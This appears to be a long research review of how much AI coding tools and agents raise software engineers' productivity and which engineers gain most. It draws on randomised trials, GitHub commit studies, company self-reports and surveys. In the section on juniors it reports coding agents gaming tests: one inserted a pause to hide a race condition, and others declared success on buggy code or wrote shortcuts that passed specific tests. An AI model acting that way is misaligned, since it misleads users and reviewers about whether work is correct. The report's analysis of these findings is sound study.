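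Heavy users of Cursor are far more likely than others to run agents in parallel. *The asymmetry of token consumption*, a post by Hollick on Cursor's website, groups users by how engaged they are with the product. Over 28 days, 86.6% of the most engaged group, apparently the top 1%, started an agent while at least one other was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. For at least two others, the shares were 40.4% and 3.1%.

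This does not show that parallel work causes high output, or even that it is a special skill. Someone who starts 200 agents a month has many more chances to overlap two of them than someone who starts 10. Activity varied widely in Jellyfish's data, where the median person who ran four or more agents at once at their peak was active for 32.5 hours a month, and the median person who never ran two at once was active for 0.7 hours. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject, since Cursor earns money when customers run more agents and Jellyfish sells tools for managing the results.

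METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 to estimate how much time coding agents saved them (*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, 2026). An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken to do the same work without AI, and METR divided that estimate by the time the person had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to about 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio averaged at least 2.32 agents at a time, not counting sub-agents, and the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52.

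If output rose in proportion to the number of agents, the top person's extra agents would account for a gap of 1.5 to 2.2 times, much less than the gap between 1.5 and 13. The rest could come from larger tasks and higher success rates, as the multiplication model implies, or from errors in the estimates. METR treats the ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain because people also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Without AI, one employee would have skipped nearly half of a sample of their AI-assisted work, measured by estimated time.

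### Whether the limit is moving

OpenAI's staff show that engineers can run well over two agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the week before 11 June 2026. It counted two agents as parallel if they worked in separate conversations and overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

| Codex users | Never ran agents in parallel |
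|---|---|
| Individual accounts | 63.9% |
| Organisations outside OpenAI | 67.4% |
| OpenAI staff | 10.7% |

Among OpenAI staff, 28.6% had at least five agents running at some point in the week. A fixed limit on human attention cannot explain why people using the same tool differ so much in how many agents they run. OpenAI's employees know the models well, face no limits on how much AI they use, and share their methods with colleagues. Almost all of them (96.2%) also used "skills", written instructions that an agent can reuse, compared with 30.4% of users in other organisations. Skills reduce the effort each agent requires from the engineer, who does not have to explain the same procedure again.

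Even among OpenAI's employees, the median user's agents worked for a total of only 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, they worked for about 71 hours that day, the equivalent of three agents running around the clock.

Agent use among OpenAI's researchers then rose quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that before June, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday people worked. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cites the company's October figures of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, with more than two thirds of researchers reaching an average daily peak of at least four agents.

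The June and October figures on parallel agents are not directly comparable, because the June study covered all OpenAI staff and counted separate conversations, while the company's September figures covered researchers and included sub-agents. Sub-agents also weaken the link between the number of agents and the attention they need, since an engineer can give one instruction to a main agent that divides the work among ten others. This raises her agent count tenfold without changing how many results she can check.

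The success rates are a better guide to whether the limit on output has moved. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. To put these rates into the model, suppose tasks in the first group take a person 3 hours, tasks in the second take 6, and each attempt needs 10 minutes of the engineer's attention.

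| Task size | Hours of human work finished per hour of attention, March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 6 hours | 4.7 | 12.6 |

On these assumptions, an hour of attention produced two to nearly three times as much in October as in March. The researchers were also choosing different tasks by then, so some of the improvement may come from better judgement about what to delegate. That judgement is a skill, and it could widen the gap between people who have it and those who do not.

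The table may also overstate the figures for larger tasks, because it allows only 10 minutes to check work that would have taken a person most of a day. If checking a six-hour task takes 15 minutes instead, its October figure falls from 12.6 to 8.4, almost the same as for the three-hour task. Helping an agent during a run also takes attention. In OpenAI's data for the first seven months of 2026, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

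## How much AI tools raise the average engineer's output

Estimates of the average engineer's gain from AI tools range from a few percent to more than 45-fold. Much of the spread comes from differences in what people measure. Researchers who time the same tasks with and without AI find the smallest gains, and companies that count the code their staff produce report the largest.

### Timing the same tasks with and without AI

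*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Participants could use AI only on randomly chosen tasks, so those tasks should not differ systematically from the rest. The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their project for an average of five years.

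Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The tasks took two hours on average. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models of the time, but they could use any tool or none. Because the developers had described the tasks before the coin toss, they could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

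In the trial, tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of the work to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its work, or doing nothing on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests that the AI helped little when developers already knew what to write.

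Developers also produced 47% more lines of code for each hour the work was forecast to take when they could use AI. A manager who counted lines would have recorded a large gain even though the tasks took longer.

Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might well save time. The trial also tested tools from early 2025, so its result may not hold for current ones. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) published the estimates in February. The table's last column converts changes in task time into changes in output. For example, an engineer whose tasks take 18% less time can finish 1/0.82, or 1.22, times as many.

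| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Output per hour, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both later intervals include zero, so the figures are compatible with no effect, but also with a returning developer finishing 1.6 times as much work.

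METR called its new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large gain from AI if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. In an invented example, a developer has eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts her total from 36 hours to 18. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, the total is 16 hours either way, and AI appears to save no time.

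Another participant completed none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true gain, but that the data were only very weak evidence of its size.

Async agents create a different difficulty, because time per task is not well defined when engineers work on several tasks at once. The problem is greatest for those who direct the most agents. Some participants worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran and found it hard to report how long each task took. If an agent ran for 40 minutes and the engineer then spent 10 minutes checking its work, the engineer could report either 50 minutes or 10.

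METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, and trials that assign each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning developers would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but it would give keen AI users even more reason not to take part.

### Counting commits before and after adoption

Researchers can study public records without asking anyone to give up AI, but people often take up a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the tools from this effect of timing, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

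The researchers first had to find out when each person started using AI. For Copilot, they used confidential subscription and usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Claude Code reads a file named CLAUDE.md when it starts a conversation, so they took a developer's first change to such a file as the starting date. Codex marks its pull requests with a standard prefix. They left out anyone who had not made a commit at least 11 weeks before starting, since many people open an account only to try out a tool.

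They then paired each adopter with a developer who had made a similar number of commits over the previous 12 weeks and had opened a pull request on the corresponding date one year earlier. Someone who started using Claude Code in September 2025 might be compared with someone who opened a pull request in September 2024. A comparison within the same year would have been misleading because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. But the estimate also includes the effect of any other change in how people used GitHub between the two years.

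The table shows the average gain in weekly commits in each of three periods after adoption. The gain is relative to each developer's own average before adoption and to the change in the paired developer's commits.

| Tool | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Sync agents | 115% | 90% | 109% |
| Async agents | 85% | 44% | 34% |

Demirer and colleagues prefer the last column because people experiment a lot at first. Its standard errors are below three percentage points, so chance is not a serious concern. The figure for async agents counts only commits in the agent's own pull requests, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output. The figure for sync agents counts the remaining commits, which lets the researchers separate the two effects in people who use both.

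The three gains add up to 179%, which Demirer and colleagues round to a cumulative effect of 180%. The sum combines different groups of developers. The autocomplete figure comes from developers who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 and averaged about 18 commits a week. Those who took up agents in 2025 averaged about 6.

Demirer and colleagues applied the method to two tools without AI to test whether it would find gains where none existed. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription that adds some features, and Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. For both tools, commits jumped at first and then fell back. In the long run they were 14% higher for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no effect, and 23% higher for Docker, which may really help developers.

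These results matter more for the smaller gains. Subtracting the whole Docker figure from the sync agents' 109% would still leave 86 percentage points. For autocomplete, the closest comparison is GitHub Pro, which the researchers also measured in 2022. Subtracting its 14% from autocomplete's gain leaves 22 points, close to the 26% that earlier field experiments found for the same kind of tool.

Better models seem to account for much of the growth in the agents' effect. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain for people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release declined and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's strongest models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 arrived on 24 November 2025. If practice were the main cause, the gain should have climbed steadily. Early users of Copilot's autocomplete, whose underlying model stayed the same throughout 2022,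 showed no such rise. The data end in March 2026 and models have improved since, so the gains may well be larger now.

#### The average gain and the total gain

The 109% is an average of individual percentage gains. What matters for an organisation's capacity is the growth in total output, which can be very different. Suppose Paul goes from 4 commits to 8 and Ines from 16 to 20. Paul gains 100% and Ines 25%, so the average gain is 62.5%, but their combined output rises from 20 to 28, or 40%.

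Less active developers had the largest percentage gains in the GitHub data, so the average gains are larger than the growth in total commits. Demirer and colleagues report gains for four groups, from least to most active. Weighting each group's gain by its number of commits gives a rough estimate of the growth in total commits.

| Tool | Average of individual gains | Approximate gain in total commits |
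|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 36% | 23% |
| Sync agents | 109% | 70% |
| Async agents | 34% | 11% |
| Sum | 179% | 104% |

On this estimate, the developers together made about twice as many commits as before, and not nearly three times as many.

The figures may not apply to companies. Half of those who adopted Claude Code had made no more than about three commits a week in public projects, so many of them were probably not writing public code full-time. The main data also leave out private repositories, where most companies keep their code. Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that it had identified only 24% of the people using GitHub's async agent, although it captured 73% of their use.

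The gain in commits also varied by tool, at 199% for Claude Code, 94% for Codex and 43% for GitHub's sync agent. This may be due to differences between the users rather than the tools. Demirer and colleagues suspect that Claude Code attracted more sophisticated programmers, since people mostly use it through a command line.

### What AI companies report about themselves

Engineers at AI companies may show where others are heading, but the figures these companies publish are the largest and the hardest to interpret.

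In October 2026 Anthropic published an S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. According to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), the filing says that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, now writes 90% of Claude's code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports from the same filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

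The two figures are consistent only if Claude's share is well above 90% or if they measure different things. If code output per engineer rose 45-fold and people still wrote 10% of it, each engineer would be writing 4.5 times as much by hand as the average engineer wrote in total in 2024. Claude's share would have to be about 98% for people to write no more than they did then.

Anthropic had reported a few months earlier that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The two baselines differ, so dividing 45 by 8 does not give the growth between the two quarters.

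Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold figure might imply for research. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as one written before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. In every model, coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presented this as his own opinion, and some colleagues disagreed. In a July article on measuring AI's contribution to research, METR (2026) cautioned that the amount of code a company produces is difficult to translate into research productivity.

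Among the GitHub developers whom Demirer and colleagues studied, sync agents raised the number of lines changed by 741%, to 8.4 times the earlier level, but raised commits to only 2.1 times. Treating lines as the input and commits as the output gives an output elasticity of about 0.35. At that elasticity, Anthropic's figure of 45 times as many lines would correspond to about 3.7 times as many commits. This is a rough extrapolation from public projects to a company that works very differently, but it shows how much more a count of lines can rise than other measures of output.

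OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gives the company's own figures on lines of code, research experiments and the work that agents finish without help. The agents' 46% success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours is an average over very different kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring new models as they train and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

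Converting agents' success rate into a gain for the people who use them requires further assumptions. Suppose a researcher does only one kind of task. Agents finish some of these tasks without any of the researcher's attention, and the researcher does the rest by hand.

| Share of tasks that agents finish | Researcher's output, compared with no agents |
|---|---|
| 25% (code for running models) | 1.3 times |
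| 46% (all two- to four-hour tasks) | 1.9 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 4.8 times |

The true gain could be larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, or smaller, because delegating work to them and checking it takes time. Engineers who mostly write difficult code should gain much less than those who do a lot of routine monitoring.

OpenAI said in a September post that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and rose with the use of Codex. OpenAI's computing power also grew substantially over the period, which can let researchers run more experiments even without better tools.

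The research group Epoch AI has tried to estimate effort instead of counting lines. Three AI models each look at a pull request's description, the size of the change to each file and a sample of the code, then estimate how many hours a person would have needed. Epoch AI takes the median estimate. It did this for 7,524 pull requests and divided the hours among the people who worked on them. Needless lines should inflate this measure less than a line count, but the result depends on how well the models estimate human effort.

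### What engineers say they gain

Researchers can use surveys to ask about the value of work, which timed tasks and commit counts don't capture. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. Of these, 87 were software engineers, and most of the others were academics, researchers, founders or managers. METR asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful the person's work had become.

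The gain in speed and the gain in value can differ greatly if people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, as some of METR's own staff do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the working week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week, the speed gain is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times. The value gain may be small, because the website was never important.

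The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. The median estimate of the value gain was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

METR warns that such answers may be much too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may hold unusual views about AI. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judged their own speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest value gains of any group.

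The trial provides a rough way to correct the estimates. Developers in the trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, which corresponds to 1.25 times the output, but the measured figure was 0.84 times, so they overstated their output by about half. If the survey's respondents overstated theirs to the same degree, the doubling in value they reported would fall to about 1.3 times. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same size, and the survey covered many more kinds of work than the trial did.

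Seven respondents reported a value gain of ten times or more on at least two questions, and METR examined their answers in detail. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It had doubts about two more and too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in quantity or speed than in value.

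Developers' reports to Atlassian, which makes project planning and tracking software, have moved in the opposite direction. In its 2025 survey of 3,500 developers and managers in six countries, 68% said AI saved them more than 10 hours a week (Atlassian, 2025). According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share saving 10 or more hours fell to 26% in the 2026 survey. Only 28% said they had noticeably less friction in their work than before AI.

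An engineer who saves 10 hours in a 40-hour week and spends them on similar work produces a third more. If the 2025 answers were accurate, most developers had gained at least that much, while METR's trial was measuring a slowdown at about the same time. Many developers may have been too optimistic, and the fall may be partly a correction.

The question about hours also becomes harder to answer as AI changes the job. An engineer who finishes twice as many tasks with AI but still works 40 hours may not feel that she has saved any time. Developers who have used AI for two years may not remember clearly how long tasks took without it. The fall from 68% to 26% is therefore weak evidence that AI became less useful, but it suggests that few developers outside the AI companies feel anything like a 45-fold gain.

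Some of the time developers saved may also have created work for other people. In the 2026 survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output.

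## Which engineers gain most from AI tools

AI widens the relative gap between engineers only if those who already produced more also gain a larger percentage, so an average gain cannot show whether the gap has widened. Researchers have looked for that pattern in company trials, public code and Cursor's usage records, and they disagree about who gains most.

### Newer developers and autocomplete

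The most careful experiments on this question tested Copilot's autocomplete, which agents have since overtaken. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomised trials with 4,867 developers in total, which Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer started in 2022 and 2023. Each company offered Copilot to a random group of developers and made the others wait, for about eight months at Microsoft and up to six weeks at the manufacturer. The developers did their normal work, and the researchers counted the pull requests they completed.

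Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and the share reached 42.5% only after the company sent reminders five months later. A direct comparison of the two groups would understate Copilot's effect on its users, because the group with access includes people who never opened it. Cui and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in the share of people using the tool. If the group with access produces 5% more and its share of Copilot users is 20 percentage points higher, the users must have gained about 25%.

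Copilot users completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. When the three companies were analyzed separately, only Microsoft had a statistically significant gain in pull requests.

Microsoft also shared its developers' hire dates and job levels, so the researchers could compare groups. They split the developers at the median length of service, which was between two and four years, and at the median number of pull requests before the trial.

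| Microsoft developers | Gain in pull requests | Gain in commits |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter service | 39% | 27% |
| Longer service | 13% | 8% |
| Junior level | 40% | 21% |
| Senior level | 7% | 16% |
| Fewer pull requests before the trial | 33% | 28% |
| More pull requests before the trial | 24% | 14% |

Newer, more junior and less productive developers gained more in every comparison, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The widest gap in pull requests was between junior and senior levels, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The comparisons also overlap because recent hires are often junior, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

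Only the split by earlier pull requests bears directly on whether output is super-linear in skill, and the gains in that split differ only slightly. If one developer completed four pull requests in the time another completed one, gains of 24% and 33% respectively would raise their output to 4.96 and 1.33. The ratio would fall from 4 to 3.7, while the difference would grow from 3 pull requests to 3.6.

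Part of the pattern may come from differences in continued use. By the end of the study, 82% of shorter-tenured developers had tried Copilot, compared with 72% of longer-tenured ones, and the shorter-tenured group was more likely to still be using it a month or more after starting. Cui and colleagues counted anyone who had ever used Copilot as a user, so longer-tenured developers who tried it and gave up lower the estimated gain for their group.

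### Gains by earlier activity on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues estimated that sync agents raised commits by 109% on average. They also divided the GitHub developers they studied into four equal groups by how many commits they made before adopting a tool. The table shows each group's gain in weekly commits 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Activity before adoption | Autocomplete | Sync agents | Async agents |
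|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 85% | 217% | 105% |
| Second quarter | 26% | 113% | 35% |
| Third quarter | 21% | 79% | 17% |
| Most active quarter | 21% | 62% | 7% |

This kind of comparison can mislead, because developers who produced unusually little before adopting AI tend to return to their normal output afterwards whether or not they use it. Someone who adopted AI just after two months of leave would seem to have gained a lot from it. Demirer and colleagues reduced the problem by sorting developers by the average of their own earlier commits and those of the developer they were paired with.

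For every generation of tool, the percentage gain is smaller for more active engineers. The gains look different when converted to commits. For sync agents, multiplying each group's average weekly commits before adoption by its percentage gain gives roughly the following increases.

| Activity before adoption | Commits a week before | Commits a week after | Extra commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
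| Second quarter | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 33.5 | 12.8 |

Before adoption, the most active quarter of engineers made about 52 times as many commits as the least active quarter. After adoption they made about 26 times as many, but the absolute gap widened from about 20 commits a week to about 32. In the formula output = A × x^b, where x is skill measured by earlier commits, the change in the ratio corresponds to a b of about 0.83, so output rises less than proportionally with skill.

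Multiplying group averages gives only an approximate result. The 62% is an average of individual percentage gains, and the busiest members of the top quarter probably gained less than its quieter members, so the group's total output rose by less than 62%. The conclusions hold even if the error is large, though. The absolute gap would still have widened if the most active quarter had gained as little as 5%, and the relative gap would still have narrowed if that quarter had gained twice the estimate.

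Comparing the top and bottom quarters is also odd for an employer. Developers in the bottom quarter made one public commit every two and a half weeks, so few of them can have been writing public code full-time. Comparing the top two quarters is closer to comparing colleagues. With sync agents, the ratio between those quarters fell only from 4.9 to 4.5, which corresponds to a b of about 0.94, while the difference grew from 16.5 commits a week to 26. With autocomplete, both quarters gained 21%, so the ratio did not change. AI therefore multiplied output by nearly the same factor in both of these more active quarters.

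Async agents follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. The agents' own commits added about 0.3 a week for the least active quarter of engineers, a 105% increase from a very low base, and about 1.4 a week for the most active quarter.

The data don't show how much the rare engineers in the popular claim gained. A quarter of all developers is a broad group, so a few people at the very top could have gained far more than 62% without raising the average much.

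### Experience and the use of AI-written code

The best-known evidence that AI widens the gap comes from Daniotti et al. (2026), published in *Science*. They measured how much of each developer's code AI had written, whereas most studies have data only on whether someone had access to a tool. They collected more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers in six countries, all to public Python projects.

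The researchers trained a program called a classifier to recognise AI-written code. They began with functions (self-contained blocks of code) that people had written in 2018, before capable AI tools existed. One language model described each function in English, and a different model wrote new code from the description. This gave them pairs of functions that did the same job, one written by a person and one by AI. Given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI's work about 96% of the time.

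By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Developers who had just joined GitHub used it for 37% of their code, and the most experienced for 27%. Daniotti et al. compared the commits of each of 100,097 American developers across quarters with different levels of AI use, adjusting for changes that affected everyone. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The increase was 6.2% among senior developers and not statistically significant among early-career developers. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Simone Daniotti, the lead researcher, said in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Senior developers were also the ones who started combining software libraries (packages of ready-made code) in ways that were new to them.

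This result reversed the expectation in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), a preprint of the same study by Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues. They had found that newcomers used AI more and reasoned that, other things equal, this would narrow the gap between junior and senior developers. The *Science* article suggests that experienced developers gain more, despite using AI less, because they are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes.

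The effect is small, however. If a senior developer made four times as many commits as an early-career colleague, and gained 6.2% while the colleague gained nothing, the ratio would rise from 4 to 4.25. The true gains are probably larger, because the classifier mislabels some functions, which dilutes the estimated effect of AI. But developers may use AI more in quarters when they are busy anyway, which would make the estimate too high. The data also end in 2024, before most developers had agents.

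The main evidence on experience and coding agents comes from Suproteem Sarkar, a University of Chicago researcher who studied Cursor users. Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way of generating code. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with eight that did not. After the agent became the default, weekly code merges rose 39% in the organisations with access relative to the others. The share of merged changes that teams later reversed did not change significantly.

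Sarkar also examined how often 86,665 developers accepted the code that Cursor produced. Each additional 6.6 years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher acceptance rate for the agent's code, after controlling for role, industry and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced workers accepted more suggestions. Experienced developers were somewhat more likely to ask the agent for a plan before any code, and people who planned first accepted more of the code that followed. This fits the idea that agents are more useful to people who can specify a task well, while autocomplete mostly saves typing and looking things up.

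Acceptance is a weak measure of output, though. People may accept code because it is good or because they cannot see what is wrong with it. Designers, most of whom are not programmers, accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. In the Microsoft trial, the less productive developers accepted slightly more of Copilot's suggestions than the more productive ones (25.9% against 24.2%). Even if every accepted change were equally useful, about 20 more years of experience (three steps of 6.6 years) would raise acceptance by a factor of only about 1.2, if the relation held that far.

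The 39% is an average for whole organisations, so it does not show which engineers produced the extra merges. The comparison group was also small, with only eight organisations. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) quotes a blog post by Cursor's president, Oskar Schulz, who wrote that no single definitive measure of AI's economic effect on software engineering exists yet.

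### The argument that agents hold juniors back

*Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI* argues that agents give senior engineers an "AI boost" and impose an "AI drag" on people early in their careers, who lack the judgement to steer agents and check their work. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud business, and Scott Hanselman, a Microsoft vice president responsible for its developer community, wrote the article, which appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes it as a peer-reviewed opinion piece.

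Their main example is a program that crashed because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two parts running at the same time acts first. The agent inserted a short pause, which can make such a crash rare enough for the tests to pass but doesn't remove the fault. An inexperienced developer who saw the tests pass might well have merged the change. An engineer who understood synchronisation challenged it, and the agent then conceded that its reasoning had been wrong.

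Russinovich and Hanselman point out that an agent may also abandon correct reasoning when a user wrongly challenges it, so asking the agent whether it is sure does not replace knowing the answer. They report dozens of similar cases from several projects, in which agents duplicated code, declared success on code with serious bugs, or wrote shortcuts that passed particular tests and failed elsewhere.

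If they are right, a senior engineer has the kind of compounding advantage that Ines had over Paul. An inexperienced developer may even lower the team's output, because someone else has to find hidden faults later.

The article gives few measurements of either effect. Russinovich and Hanselman say that experienced developers often finish complex tasks several times faster with agents, and they describe a Microsoft project called Societas, in which seven part-time engineers built a preview version of an office agent in 10 weeks. AI wrote 98% of its more than 110,000 lines of code. They do not say how long the same people would have taken without AI, or how a team of juniors would have done with the same tools. Both work for a company that sells coding agents, although their warning about juniors is unlikely to help sales.

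Russinovich and Hanselman recommend continuing to hire beginners, who reduce capacity at first, an effect familiar from Brooks's law. They think this loss is worth accepting because beginners are the only source of future senior engineers. Each experienced mentor, or "preceptor", would train three to five beginners on a real product for at least a year. Coding assistants would have a mode that asks beginners questions and explains its steps before giving them code.

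### Why the results differ

The researchers compared different groups of people, using different tools and different measures of success.

| Study | Tools | How it groups engineers | Measure | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete, 2022–23 | Service, job level, earlier pull requests | Pull requests | Newer, junior and less productive developers, though the differences may be chance |
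| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete in 2022, agents from 2025 | Earlier commits | Commits | Less active developers in percentage terms, more active ones in extra commits |
| Daniotti et al. | All AI tools to the end of 2024 | Career stage | Commits | Senior developers |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | Years of work experience | Share of agent code accepted | More experienced developers |

Earlier activity is a poor guide to seniority. A principal engineer who spends most of her week on designs, reviews and meetings may make two commits, while a second-year developer on the same team makes 20. Suppose that with AI she makes five, because she can hand small jobs to an agent between meetings, and he makes 24. She gains 150% and he gains 20%. Demirer and colleagues would record a large gain for a less active developer, Daniotti et al. would record a large gain for a senior one, and both results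 would be correct. Daniotti et al. cite earlier research in which access to AI let senior developers spend less time coordinating and more time writing code, as in this example.

Another part of the disagreement comes from the difference between relative and absolute gains. The most active developers on GitHub had the smallest percentage gains but the largest number of extra commits.

Much of the evidence does not fit well with the idea that the change from autocomplete to agents shifted the advantage from junior to senior developers. Daniotti et al. found an advantage for senior developers in data that end before agents became common. Demirer and colleagues found that less active developers still had larger percentage gains after agents arrived. Sarkar's acceptance rates support the idea, but nobody has yet shown such a shift with a measure of output.

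Commit and pull request counts also don't capture the problem that most worries Russinovich and Hanselman. A commit that hides a race condition with a pause counts as much as one that fixes it. If a senior colleague later spends a day tracing the fault, the colleague's count falls. Suppose a junior makes five more commits a week with AI and the senior who reviews them makes three fewer. A study of individuals would find that AI helps juniors and hurts seniors, although the junior's extra work caused the senior's loss. Daniotti et al. acknowledge that they did not account for such effects between co-workers. Measuring them would require randomly assigning whole teams to mixes of experience and tools, which none of these researchers has done.

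Experience in a job also differs from experience with a tool. Tasks took longer with AI on average in METR's early-2025 trial, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the one participant with more than 50 hours of practice on Cursor worked 38% faster with AI. One person's result is weak evidence, but all the participants were experienced programmers, so seniority cannot explain why this one did so much better.

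### How far gains vary from person to person

One independent analyst used METR's published data from its second trial, which began in August 2025, to estimate a separate gain for each developer. Across the whole sample, AI cut the time per task by about 6%, which corresponds to 1.06 times the output. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%, which corresponds to 1.33 times the output.

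The statistical method pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when that person completed few tasks. This stops a few lucky results from looking like a great talent for AI, but it can understate real differences. The analyst did not calculate how uncertain the individual estimates are.

Gains also varied with the task. AI cut the time taken by about 12% on tasks where developers had forecast it would save at least an hour, and by about 5% on the rest. The forecasts were far too optimistic, but they were somewhat useful for predicting where AI would help more. An engineer who is good at picking the tasks where AI helps could gain more than a colleague who uses it for everything.

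These figures allow a rough test of the 10x claim. Suppose the developer who saved 25% of the time per task was already four times as productive as a typical colleague, who saved 6%. That lead would grow to about five times. To reach 10 times, the stronger developer would have had to save about 62%. The analysis does not show whether the developers who gained most were already the most productive, so even the increase from four to five times depends on an untested assumption.

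METR found that many developers did not want to work without AI, so the people with the largest gains may be missing from the sample. To test the effect, the analyst assumed that half of all developers and tasks were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. The estimated time saving rose from 6% to about 20%, or 1.25 times the output. This calculation cannot account for gains larger than any the trial recorded. METR also considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who run several agents at once, the group in which proponents expect to find the new 10x engineers.

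## Heavy AI users and the return on extra AI spending

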